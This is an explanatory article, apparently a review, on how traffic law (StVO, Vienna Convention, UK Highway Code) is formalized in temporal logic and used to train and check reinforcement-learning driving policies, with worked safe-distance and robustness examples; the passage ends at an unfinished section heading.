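# Reinforcement learning of driving policies that comply with formalized traffic rules

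## Why a learned driving policy needs explicit traffic rules

An automated vehicle has to obey traffic law, which is written in prose for people. Over the past decade or so, researchers have translated parts of it into logical formulas that a computer can check. More recently, they have used such formulas to train or restrict driving policies learned by trial and error. A *policy* maps what a vehicle observes to what it does next, and the *ego vehicle* is the vehicle that the policy controls. The *motion planner* chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds; a policy can do this itself or guide a conventional planner. Researchers check a rule against a *trajectory*, the sequence of vehicle states over time. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and recordings of human traffic.

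Automated vehicles will face the same regulations as human drivers, or stricter ones, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Needs for Traffic Regulation Data in Automated Driving System Development*. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should state these regulations explicitly and in one place, but usually leave them implicit in scattered parts of the vehicle's software. The problem is worse with a learned policy, which may have no code for a given rule, only the weights of a neural network.

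Two legal texts come up repeatedly: the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually cited as the Vienna Convention, and Germany's Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO). The convention came into force in 1977, and states that join must bring their own traffic rules into line with it, as LegaCarta's guide to the treaty, *Convention on Road Traffic*, explains. The StVO's opening section, reproduced in lexmea's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, requires constant caution and mutual consideration, which nobody can compute from a speed and a position. Other sections are concrete enough to measure. The StVO is also amended over time. The version in the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013) includes an amendment of January 2026, so a formula from 2020 may need checking against newer wording.

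The third text is the UK Highway Code. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) turned a few of its rules into executable checks in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. The checks cover speed limits and speed suited to the conditions (Rules 124 and 125), following distance (Rule 126), and the "hierarchy of road users" (Rules H1 and H2), which puts more responsibility on those who can do more harm and sets out when drivers should give way to pedestrians.

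### Reinforcement learning in brief

Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describe reinforcement learning as a loop. At each time step the learning agent receives a *state* (for a car: its own speed and position, nearby vehicles, the route), picks an *action* (a lane change, say, or a steering angle and an acceleration), and gets back a number, the *reward*. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, the total that the agent tries to maximize, the *return*, is

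$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ determines how much a future traffic violation affects the current decision. Suppose running a red light carries a 10-point penalty and the light is twenty steps away. The penalty counts for about 1.2 points in the current decision if γ = 0.9 and about 8.2 points if γ = 0.99.

A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy from there on. The Q-value gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. Many driving systems use an *actor-critic* design, which trains two components together. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of the value function, used to evaluate the actor's actions.

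Reinforcement learning has no built-in reference to traffic law. The designer decides what earns reward, and Li and colleagues report that driving systems typically use a weighted sum of terms such as progress, safety and comfort. Compliance with traffic rules is sometimes one of those terms. Without it, a designer might still hope that the policy will drive lawfully, either because a car that avoids crashes will mostly drive legally or because a car that imitates people will learn the rules from them.

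### Avoiding collisions is not compliance

Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, tested the first hope directly. They took 34 traffic signs, wrote an automatic checker for each, and built 29 kinds of scenario in a simulator using real Moscow street layouts. They designed the scenarios to induce violations. In the routing tests, for instance, the shortest route to the destination uses a street that the sign closes. They measured the share of trials in which the planner both obeyed the sign and reached its destination.

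CaRL, a reinforcement learning planner rewarded mainly for completing the route, reached its destination in 73.7% of trials, but it both arrived and kept the rule in only 2.9% of trials. The rate of doing both was 3.2% for another reinforcement learning planner, 5.9% for a planner trained by imitation, and 9.0% for the best of the standard planners, a hand-written car-following model.

The 2.9% figure does not estimate how lawfully the planners would drive in ordinary traffic, because none of the standard planners had explicit access to the rules and Smirnova and colleagues designed the scenes so that default behavior would fail. The results also don't show that a policy cannot learn the signs. The imitation planner's score rose to 72.3% after it was given the signs as input and fine-tuned on trajectories that followed the rules. On a smaller set of paired trials, hiding the signs' identity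 again cut the score from 72.8% to 15.4%. The policy needed the rule as an input, and general driving skill did not make up for its absence.

Collision rate was a useful proxy for the combined score overall, with a rank correlation of −0.93 across nine planners. For routing signs, the correlation was only 0.07, though most planners scored zero there, so the figure rests on a few. A weak correlation is roughly what one would expect, since a car can drive down a closed street without hitting anybody.

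### Copying human drivers is not compliance either

Human drivers break traffic rules, which weakens the second hope. Much of the evidence comes from highD, a dataset published in 2018 with about 16 hours of drone recordings of German highway traffic. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, most of them from highD, against formalized German rules. About 63% kept a safe distance throughout and about 78% kept to the speed limit, but only 37% obeyed every rule tested.

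One lapse in a recording of several seconds is enough to fail a vehicle, so that last figure sounds worse than it is. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle and colleagues (2020) counted time instead of vehicles and found that recorded German drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time. They also assumed a longer reaction time (one second instead of 0.3), which makes the rule harder to keep. Drivers break some other rules much less often. In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) flagged fewer than 2% of road users for crossing a solid line in each of the four datasets they examined, and some of those flags were probably due to sensor noise. A policy that imitated human drivers perfectly would therefore tailgate rather often but rarely cross solid lines.

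Machine-made demonstrations can also break traffic rules. Dagda and colleagues collected theirs in CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator that gives researchers exact information about the scene. The demonstrator was an automated agent that followed its route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. A policy trained to imitate it passed 92.9% of the rule checks on held-out data, but failed the check for giving way to pedestrians every time it applied. On roads labeled icy, the policy kept a suitable speed in only 43.6% of cases, which Dagda and colleagues attribute to noncompliant demonstrations. The icy label is questionable because they describe collecting data in clear and rainy weather. It may be an error by the vision-language model that read the images, but this would not affect the pedestrian result.

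Even flawless demonstrations would give a policy incomplete information about traffic rules. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) points out that most frames in a driving log show a car holding its lane at near-constant speed, so moments when a rule requires the driver to change course or speed are rare in the training data. A recorded trajectory also shows that the driver stopped, but not which light or stop line was the reason.

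Reinforcement learning poses a further problem because the agent learns by trying actions. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an early phase of training in which the agent tries all viable actions, frequently ending in collisions or near misses. An agent that has not yet learned to avoid collisions will not respect a no-overtaking sign either. This exploration is acceptable in a simulator, where it only takes time, but not on a road. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) says that unconstrained exploration keeps these methods out of many safety-critical uses. Even after training converges, the policy may still pick a bad action because the network only approximates the value of each action.

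### A language for rules about time

Stating traffic rules explicitly requires a language that can describe events over time, because a single moment is often not enough to judge whether a vehicle has broken a rule. For example, if another car cuts in front of the ego vehicle, the gap can fall below the safe distance through no fault of the ego vehicle. The formalization by Maierhofer and colleagues allows three seconds to restore the distance, so whether a short gap is a violation depends on what happened just before.

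Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for such statements about sequences. It starts from *predicates*, basic true-or-false statements such as "in the same lane", joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds operators for time. Three of these do most of the work:

- **Always** (written G, for "globally"): the car always stays below the speed limit.
- **Eventually** (F, for "future"): a car waiting at a stop sign eventually drives on.
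- **Until** (U): the car keeps slowing down until the pedestrian has reached the sidewalk.

The operators nest. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, write the pedestrian rule as

$$G\,\big(\text{pedestrian on road} \rightarrow (\text{slow down}\; U\; \text{pedestrian on sidewalk})\big)$$

or, in words: at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, slow down until she reaches the sidewalk. On the usual definition of "until", the second event must actually happen. If the pedestrian never leaves the road, the formula comes out false however carefully the car behaves. Small mismatches of this kind between a sentence and its formula are easy to miss.

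Three versions of temporal logic dominate the driving literature. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) expresses only the order of events, so it can require a car to stop before it enters a junction but not to stop within five seconds. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) adds time intervals to the operators, so $\text{slow down}\; U_{[0,5]}\; \text{stop}$ means that the car slows down and stops within five seconds. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) describes real-valued quantities that change over continuous time. It can express a speed limit as $G_{[0,T]}\,(v(t) < v_{\max})$, where $v(t)$ is the car's speed and $T$ is the length of the drive. Because such a formula compares numbers, one can also compute its *robustness*, which measures how far a trajectory is from breaking the rule or how badly it breaks it.

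### From settling liability to training policies

The formalization of traffic rules for automated vehicles began with the question of who is responsible when two autonomous vehicles collide, which Rizaldi and Althoff asked in 2015 in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*. They treated the traffic rules as requirements on the vehicle, so that a vehicle proven to have satisfied them all could not be held responsible for the crash. Using the theorem prover Isabelle, they wrote five highway rules from the Vienna Convention, plus the exemption for priority vehicles, in higher-order logic, which is more expressive than the three languages above. The input was a trace such as a car's black box might record, with continuous values for position, orientation, speed and acceleration, and discrete values for the occupied lane and the brake light.

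Rizaldi and Althoff spent most of their effort defining terms precisely. They defined "damage" to another road user as an overlap between the areas two vehicles occupy. The Convention gives no figure for a safe distance, so they assumed both cars brake equally hard at the same instant and required some gap to remain once both had stopped, with no allowance for reaction time. Their formalization omits other parts of the text. The Convention requires drivers to adapt their speed to visibility and road conditions, but the formula only compares speed with a posted limit. The braking rule permits braking only for safety reasons and requires brake lights, but they formalized only the brake-light requirement.

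The rule on keeping to the rightmost lane also contains an error. The accompanying text exempts priority vehicles and vehicles that are overtaking, but the printed formula has an "or" where it needs an "and", so it exempts only priority vehicles that are overtaking. Isabelle can verify that a checking procedure matches a formula, but people must judge whether the formula matches the law. Rizaldi and Althoff left consultation with legal experts for future work, so a court might still find that a vehicle satisfying all five of their formulas had broken the law.

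Their work involved no learning, though they suggested that a path planner could use the same checks. Maierhofer and colleagues later formalized traffic rules for German interstates in metric temporal logic, drawing on the StVO, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Learned planners that use such formulas followed. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, Huang, Mair and colleagues trained a critic with the robustness of StVO rules as its reward, then let a conventional motion planner use the critic's output to choose among trajectories.

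A learned planner can use a formalized rule in three places. The reward can add or subtract points during training according to whether, or how far, the ego vehicle follows the rule. A safety layer can test the policy's proposed action against the rule and let the vehicle carry it out only if it passes. A ranking of rules, or *rulebook*, can give the rule a priority relative to the others, so that the planner can choose which one to break when it cannot follow them all.

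## Turning a traffic regulation into a formula

A rule has to become a formula before anyone can use it in a reward, a safety layer or a rulebook. Maierhofer and colleagues set out a procedure for this in their 2020 work on German interstates, and Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later applied it to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They extract the relevant rules from legal sources, restate each one as a precise sentence in ordinary language, identify the predicates it needs, and assemble them into a formula. The ordinary-language sentence lets lawyers check the rule without reading metric temporal logic. Someone then has to choose parameter values and test the formula on recorded traffic, and these two steps affect the result as much as the logic does.

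### Choosing a provision and finding out what it means

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) notes that encoding a whole traffic code is arduous, so researchers often start with a subset such as highway driving. Much of a code is also irrelevant to driving behavior. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that only 25 of the 49 articles in the road-traffic chapter of a Chinese regulation concern how motor vehicles drive. Those 25 still broke down into 93 separate rules.

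A later claim of compliance can cover only what the researchers formalized. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, by Esterle and colleagues, covers passenger cars on dual carriageways and leaves out road signs, turn signals, parking, breakdowns and poor visibility. The intersection rules assume that the ego vehicle has a clear view of the junction. They leave out cyclists, buses, police officers directing traffic and pedestrians, so a vehicle could satisfy all of them and still cut off a pedestrian on a crosswalk.

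Maierhofer and colleagues point out that statutes are vague so that courts can judge cases in which evidence is missing. To specify the rules in detail, they used the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions, a legal commentary and lawyers' advice. The later intersection rules draw on the same kinds of sources, except for the Vienna Convention, which is less concrete than national law. The lawyers who gave feedback on these rules included two at a robotics-law center in Würzburg.

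Court decisions can greatly change a formula. Neither the StVO nor the Vienna Convention defines overtaking. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, took it to mean changing lane, passing a vehicle and returning to the original lane. But German courts count passing alone as overtaking, and Esterle and colleagues followed the courts. Under that definition, a car that stays in the right lane and passes a slower one on its left has overtaken on the wrong side. The StVO also allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, which a court interpreted as 10 km/h faster in a ruling on trucks. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used the one for trucks.

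### Condition, duty and exceptions

Esterle and colleagues split each rule into a condition, which describes when it applies, and a duty:

$$G\,(\text{condition} \rightarrow \text{duty})$$

A rule without a condition applies always. Exceptions go into the condition, each with a "not" in front of it. These can pile up, as in the rule against passing on the right. German law permits passing on the right where a lane diverges, on acceleration lanes, in dense traffic and in built-up areas, but the exception for built-up areas does not extend to motorways. The condition for the prohibition is then

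$$\neg\text{diverging lane} \wedge \neg\text{acceleration lane} \wedge \neg\text{dense traffic} \wedge (\neg\text{built-up area} \vee \text{motorway})$$

Without the brackets, the usual order of operations would make the prohibition apply to every car on a motorway, even in dense traffic.

Maierhofer and colleagues formalized the same ban on passing on the right in the same year, but they defined the exception for heavy traffic differently. Esterle and colleagues treat traffic as dense when at least eight other vehicles are within 20 m. Maierhofer and colleagues instead count the vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle in the left lane. Three of them at 60 km/h or less make a queue, which the ego vehicle may pass on the right if it is less than 20 km/h faster. Eight vehicles fit within 20 m only in slow, tightly packed traffic, so Maierhofer and colleagues' formula would often allow the ego vehicle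 to pass a line of cars moving at 50 km/h when Esterle and colleagues' formula would forbid it.

Some simplifications change what a rule demands. The StVO requires a driver who has overtaken to return to the right as soon as possible. Esterle and colleagues relaxed this to a ban on returning before there is a safe distance, so their formula allows the driver to linger in the left lane.

Sometimes two traffic rules conflict and the law does not specify which is the exception. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others merge in turn (the zipper merge). The StVO does not list the zipper merge as an exception to the right of way, so Esterle and colleagues regard the two rules as contradictory and ask legislators to clarify them. They formalized the zipper merge and left the right of way for future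 work.

### Predicates and parameters

A vehicle must be able to compute every predicate from its sensors and map. Maierhofer and colleagues divide the road into *lanelets*, short stretches of lane with a left and right boundary, and join these into lanes. Two vehicles are in the same lane if their outlines touch at least one common lane. One vehicle is in front of another if its rear bumper is farther along the road than the other's front bumper.

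At many junctions, right of way can be determined by comparing numbers. Maierhofer and colleagues give each approach to an intersection a priority value based on its sign and the vehicle's intended direction. Going straight on a priority road scores 5, an approach without a sign 3, a give-way sign 2 and a stop sign 1. The vehicle with the higher value goes first, and if the values are equal, the vehicle from the right has priority.

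The other vehicle must then not "endanger" the one with priority, a word that needs numbers of its own. The ego vehicle endangers another if it

- makes the other vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or more from within 15 m,
- is in the area where their paths cross less than a second before the other arrives, or
- enters that area less than half a second after the other has left.

Other rules need numbers too. Stopping at a stop sign means standing still for three seconds within a meter of the line. At a yellow light, the vehicle must stop if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². Maierhofer and colleagues label all these values "user-defined", so another team could choose different ones.

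Yu and colleagues derived thresholds from recordings of traffic instead. One article of the Chinese traffic regulations forbids driving on the line between lanes, but every lane change crosses that line, so the formula needs a limit on how long a vehicle may stay on it. In recordings from Chinese highways, 99% of lane changes took six seconds or less from touching the line to clearing it. For articles about impeding other vehicles, they looked for margins at which no crash followed and no other vehicle noticeably braked or steered in response. They designed their monitor for enforcement and preferred missing some violations to accusing lawful drivers. Because the thresholds come from majority behavior, this method cannot reveal a violation that most drivers commit.

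### The safe distance, worked through

Section 4(1) of the StVO requires drivers to stay far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. It gives no figure. In the ordinary-language version by Maierhofer and colleagues, the ego vehicle must keep a distance that prevents a collision with any vehicle ahead in its lane, even if one or several of them stop suddenly. With the three-second allowance after a cut-in, and with shortened names, the formula is

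$$G\Big(\big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg O_{[0,t_c]}(\text{cut-in} \wedge P\,\neg\text{cut-in})\big) \rightarrow \text{safe distance}\Big)$$

Two of the operators refer to the past. O, for "once", is true if something held at some moment in the given past interval, and P, for "previously", is true if it held one time step ago. A cut-in has just begun if it is under way now but was not one step ago. If another vehicle began to cut in within the last $t_c$ = 3 seconds, the condition is false and the ego vehicle has no duty toward that vehicle yet. A checker evaluates the formula separately for every vehicle within sensor range.

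The physics is in the "safe distance" predicate. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can and the ego vehicle does the same after a reaction time δ. The ego vehicle needs a gap at least as large as the difference between their stopping distances, plus the distance it covers before it reacts:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2}{2a_{\text{ego}}} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}} + v_{\text{ego}}\,\delta$$

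Here $v$ is speed and $a$ is the maximum braking deceleration. For example, an ego vehicle at 30 m/s (108 km/h) follows another at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and both can brake at 8 m/s². Once braking, the ego vehicle needs 56.3 m to stop and the vehicle ahead needs 39.1 m, a difference of 17.2 m. If the ego vehicle's reaction time is 0.3 s, it travels another 9 m before braking, so the safe distance is 26.2 m. A reaction time of 1 s increases the distance travelled before braking to 30 m and the safe distance to 47.2 m.

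Whether a gap of 30 m is lawful therefore depends on the reaction time, which Maierhofer and colleagues set to 0.3 s and Esterle and colleagues to 1 s. The shorter time makes sense for an automated vehicle but is generous for a human driver, and Maierhofer and colleagues also applied it to recordings of human drivers. The braking values matter just as much. If the ego vehicle could brake at only 6 m/s², for example because of worn tires, the safe distance at a reaction time of 0.3 s would rise from 26.2 to 44.9 m, and the 30 m gap would again be unlawful.

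Maierhofer and colleagues also assume that the vehicle ahead can brake slightly harder than the ego vehicle (10.5 against 10 m/s²). The formula depends on this assumption because it only compares where the two vehicles come to rest. If the ego vehicle could brake at 10 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at only 5 m/s², the safe distance at the same speeds and a reaction time of 0.3 s would be −8.5 m. Any gap would then count as safe, although a faster car right behind a slower one would hit it long before either had stopped.

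The two teams also treat cut-ins differently. Esterle and colleagues make no exception for them, so a driver breaks their rule the moment another car squeezes into the gap. Maierhofer and colleagues allow three seconds, counted from when the other vehicle first crosses the line. In the Chinese highway recordings of Yu and colleagues, vehicles took about 2.8 seconds on average to cross it. If the ego vehicle waited for an average lane change there to finish before slowing down, it would have only a fraction of a second left.

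China's highway rule doesn't require these calculations. Even below 100 km/h, drivers must keep at least 50 m from the vehicle ahead, so a gap of 30 m breaks the rule whatever the reaction time. A fixed distance is much easier to formalize, but it doesn't account for the speed of the vehicle ahead.

### Trying the formula on recorded traffic

Replaying recorded traffic can reveal mistakes in the formula as well as in the driving. Esterle and colleagues replayed recordings of dense merging traffic in Germany and China. Software turned each formula into a small state machine that followed the scene step by step and flagged violations. The replays exposed errors in their predicates, which they corrected over several rounds. They also had to set some parameters separately for each site. They counted a vehicle as near the end of its lane from 55 m away in the German recordings but only from 20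 m in the Chinese ones, because the German lane starts to narrow much earlier.

Recordings contain few rare events, so Maierhofer and colleagues added other tests. They checked the right-of-way rules on drone recordings of two German junctions, produced traffic-light scenes with a traffic simulator, and built scenes by hand for every rule. In one of these, a vehicle from the right fails to give way to one on the priority road, and the checker has to flag it. About 18% of the simulated vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. This may be due more to where the simulator stops its cars than to unlawful driving.

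Researchers have also tested some checkers on real vehicles. Yu and colleagues installed their monitor on a commercial vehicle and staged three kinds of highway violation. The monitor produced results in about 1.3 milliseconds. Glatzki (2023), in *Methodology for Specifying and Testing Traffic Rule Compliance for Automated Driving*, derived the limits of legal behavior from detailed maps, which avoids formalizing the rules again for each region. Test drives with a prototype vehicle revealed defects in how it interpreted and followed the rules.

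### Translation by language models

Formalizing rules by hand takes people who know both law and logic, and they have to revise the formulas whenever the law changes. Several groups have therefore tried using language models to translate the rules.

An early attempt on traffic law came from Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*. They gave a model two worked examples, a list of permitted operators and predicates, and an instruction to break each rule into parts before writing the formula. A parser checked the grammar, and the translation that came up most often in five runs counted as the answer. They tested this on a set of 50 rules, mostly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention. With GPT-4, 72.9% of the translations were correct, against 43.8% without the step-by-step instruction. (The figures fit 35 and 21 correct out of 48, presumably the 50 rules minus the two examples.)

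All of GPT-4's formulas were grammatical. Its most common errors were wrong logical connectives, followed by wrong predicates. One rule begins "At roundabouts and crossroads", where the "and" must become a logical "or" because no vehicle is at both at once. Only the GPT models got this right. The method also did badly on formulas whose structure differed from that of the two examples.

The score measures agreement with reference formulas that people wrote, and these formulas have flaws. The StVO requires a speed at which the driver has constant control of the vehicle. Manas and colleagues found this too ambiguous and replaced such wording with conditions like "speed less than max_speed_limit" before giving the rule to the model. But the speed limit is a separate rule, and a car on ice can be out of control well below it. Another reference formula requires the ego vehicle to yield to pedestrians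 and cyclists at roundabouts and crossroads unless it is at traffic sign 205. Sign 205 is the German give-way sign, so the formula removes the duty to yield where the sign imposes it. A model that translated the sentence perfectly would reproduce this mistake, and the score would count its formula as correct.

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RESTL*, used reinforcement learning to train the translator itself. Their system turns English requirements of all kinds, not traffic law in particular, into signal temporal logic. They started with a Llama model of eight billion parameters, fine-tuned it on pairs of sentences and formulas, and then rewarded it on four counts:

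- whether the formula contained the right basic propositions,
- whether it resembled the original sentence when turned back into English,
- whether its length was close to that of the reference formula, and
- how far its text overlapped with the reference.

Formula accuracy was 68.4% on one test set and 59.9% on another, compared with 55.9% and 45.4% for the best earlier system. The metric compares each formula with the reference token by token, so an equivalent formula written differently scores lower. In a sample of 100 formulas, Fang and colleagues counted 18 errors in numerical values, 15 in operators and 6 in propositions, along with 14 cases of redundancy.

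Small errors of this kind can change what a rule requires. In one example, a signal must remain below a threshold from one to three time units later. The fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning, wrote "eventually" instead of "always", so the signal would only have to dip below the threshold once during that period. With the same mistake in a speed limit, a driver could comply by slowing down briefly and speeding the rest of the time.

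These accuracy figures come from models well behind today's best, which may do considerably better. In later work, *ReasonSTL* (2026) trains a model to use tools while it writes the formula, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into the logic-programming language PROLOG.

A translator also has to know which rules apply where. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this problem. It splits four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, and organizes traffic situations into a tree of 227 tags for features such as road type, markings, weather and other road users. An eight-billion-parameter model then judged whether each provision concerned each tagged feature. Without further help, the model found nearly all the right tags, but about four in five of the tags it assigned were wrong, partly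 because it tended to link any mention of traffic lights to intersections and crosswalks.

Jian and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a short string of numerical inputs to represent each tag's meaning. This raised the combined score for precision and completeness (F1, where 1 is perfect) to 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative. At run time, the system retrieves a provision only if the scene has every tag the provision requires. The model then sorts the provision's content into what the vehicle must do and what it must not do.

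They tested the resulting requirements on 896 distinct combinations of tags from a Chinese set of driving scenarios. Word overlap with requirements people had derived was 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, against 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. The paper reports gains of 36.9% and 38.2%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the scores roughly doubled. Word overlap is a weak test of legal accuracy, since a requirement with "left" in place of "right" would still score well. The output is also text, not temporal logic, so someone still has to supply the predicates and thresholds.

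The same work includes a field test at a national competition in China, where Jian and colleagues put a compliance monitor in the trunks of vehicles running 20 automated driving systems. The vehicles drove on real roads while software added virtual traffic around them, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. The monitor received the trajectories of the ego vehicle and the virtual traffic and checked them against the legal requirements for the scene. More than half the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crosswalks, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. Because the positions of the other traffic came from software, the test provides little evidence of how well the monitor would work with a vehicle's own imperfect perception of other road users.

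### How a mistranslation shows

A wrong formula can parse, run and produce results just like a correct one. Perfect compliance is one warning sign, because an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so a vehicle complies with any rule that never applies to it. In the test of the interstate rules, every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, on reversing and U-turns, and on leaving a free lane for emergency vehicles in a traffic jam. But no vehicle stopped, reversed or turned around in those recordings, and the emergency-lane rule never applied. Maierhofer and colleagues reasonably took the result as evidence that the formulas raise no false alarms, but it is not evidence that they would detect a real violation. Checking that requires counting how often the condition held and building scenes that should break the rule.

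The opposite fault is a rule that applies where it should not. Yu and colleagues describe a monitor that checks for illegal left turns outside no-left-turn zones. If the vehicle bases decisions on the resulting false alarms, it may behave unexpectedly.

A formula can also impose a duty that nobody can fulfill. The rule for stop signs in the intersection set is, in shortened form,

$$G\big((\text{passing stop line} \wedge \text{at stop sign} \wedge \neg\text{traffic light}) \rightarrow O\,G_{[0,3]}(\text{stop line in front} \wedge \text{standstill})\big)$$

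The formula requires a vehicle that passes the line to have stood still in front of it for three seconds at some earlier moment. If a translator drops the O, the vehicle must instead stand still in front of the line for three seconds starting at the moment it drives over it. No vehicle can do that, so the only way to comply is never to cross the line, and a policy trained on this rule could learn to wait at the stop sign forever. Software can detect such a contradiction without any recordings by checking whether any sequence of events makes both the condition and the duty true.

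Even the correct version can fail on a long drive, because the O has no time limit and the formula does not specify which stop line the vehicle stopped at. One proper stop would satisfy the formula at every later stop sign, even if the vehicle rolled through. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the scene under evaluation contains only one intersection, and they suggest updating the scene frequently in a real vehicle.

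Some mistranslations make nearly every careful driver a violator. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a car should brake when it is in reverse gear and its rear radar detects an obstacle, but the fine-tuned model left out the reverse-gear condition. In ordinary traffic, that formula would require a car to brake whenever its radar detected another car behind it. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate close to 100% probably indicates an error in the formalization. Lower rates are harder to interpret. Roughly a quarter of the lane changes in their recordings left too little distance to the vehicle behind, with similar figures in Germany and China. Drivers in both countries may cut in too closely, or the assumed reaction time of one second may be too strict. Looking at individual cases would help distinguish between these explanations.

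Other errors don't show up in the statistics. A formula that exempts drivers at a give-way sign (sign 205) from yielding would apply at a normal rate and produce a plausible share of violations, so someone who knows what the sign means has to read the formula to find the error.

### What a proof about the formula covers

Rizaldi and colleagues first wrote traffic rules in an abstract form, then defined each predicate concretely in the theorem prover Isabelle, with proofs. Isabelle could then generate the code that checks a vehicle's trajectory. This rules out errors in which the checker's arithmetic doesn't match the definitions in the rule. For example, if a safe distance is defined as one that prevents a collision under stated assumptions about braking, one can prove that the checker's arithmetic matches that definition exactly.

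The proof still depends on the assumed reaction time, braking values and list of exceptions. A prover would confirm both the 26.2 m for a reaction time of 0.3 s and the 47.2 m for one second, because each follows from its assumptions.

Althoff and colleagues want to use formal methods to ensure that vehicles comply with traffic rules, and argue that compliance "can be fully controlled" as long as other road users follow the rules. Such methods can control whether a vehicle complies with the formulas, which may differ from a court's reading of the rules. If a court took one second as the proper reaction time, a vehicle 30 m behind the one in our example would be too close, even though the proof that assumes 0.3 s would still be valid.

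## Scoring a trajectory against a rule

Checking a trajectory against a formula returns true or false, which a designer can turn directly into a reward. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024), for example, gives the agent −1 if it has broken a rule and 0 otherwise. An ego vehicle that follows 1 m too closely then gets the same −1 as one that follows 20 m too closely. If every trajectory the agent tries early in training follows too closely, all of them score −1, and the reward doesn't show which came nearest to compliance. Huang and colleagues add that a true-or-false verdict suits some duties badly, such as driving fast enough not to impede traffic.

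### Robustness, step by step

Robustness replaces the verdict with a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, give the standard definition, which builds the score of a formula from the scores of its parts. Let $f(t)$ be a measured quantity, $c$ a threshold, and φ and ψ any two formulas. The robustness ρ at time $t$ is then

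$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(f > c,\; t) &= f(t) - c \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\; t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\; t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi \vee \psi,\; t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\big) \\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\; t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t') \\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\; t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,t')
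\end{aligned}$$

The score of "φ and ψ" is the lower of the two parts' scores, because both must hold. The score of "φ or ψ" is the higher, because one is enough. "Always" works like "and" across every moment in the interval, so it takes the lowest score, and "eventually" works like "or", so it takes the highest. "If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its score is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).

As an example, take six readings of the gap to the vehicle ahead, one per second, and suppose that the safe distance is 26 m throughout. (In reality it changes with both vehicles' speeds.) The score of "the gap exceeds the safe distance" is the gap minus 26:

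| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 34 | 31 | 27 | 22 | 25 | 29 |
| Score | 8 | 5 | 1 | −4 | −1 | 3 |

"Always keep a safe distance" scores −4, the lowest value in the row, and "eventually have a safe distance" scores 8. A more lenient rule might allow a short gap as long as the distance is safe again within two seconds. Applied to seconds 0 to 3, that rule is $G_{[0,3]}F_{[0,2]}(\text{safe})$. For each of these seconds, we take the highest score from then until two seconds later, which gives 8, 5, 1 and 3. The lowest of these is 1, so the drive satisfies the lenient rule by 1 m, although it violates the strict one by 4 m.

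### Only the worst moment counts

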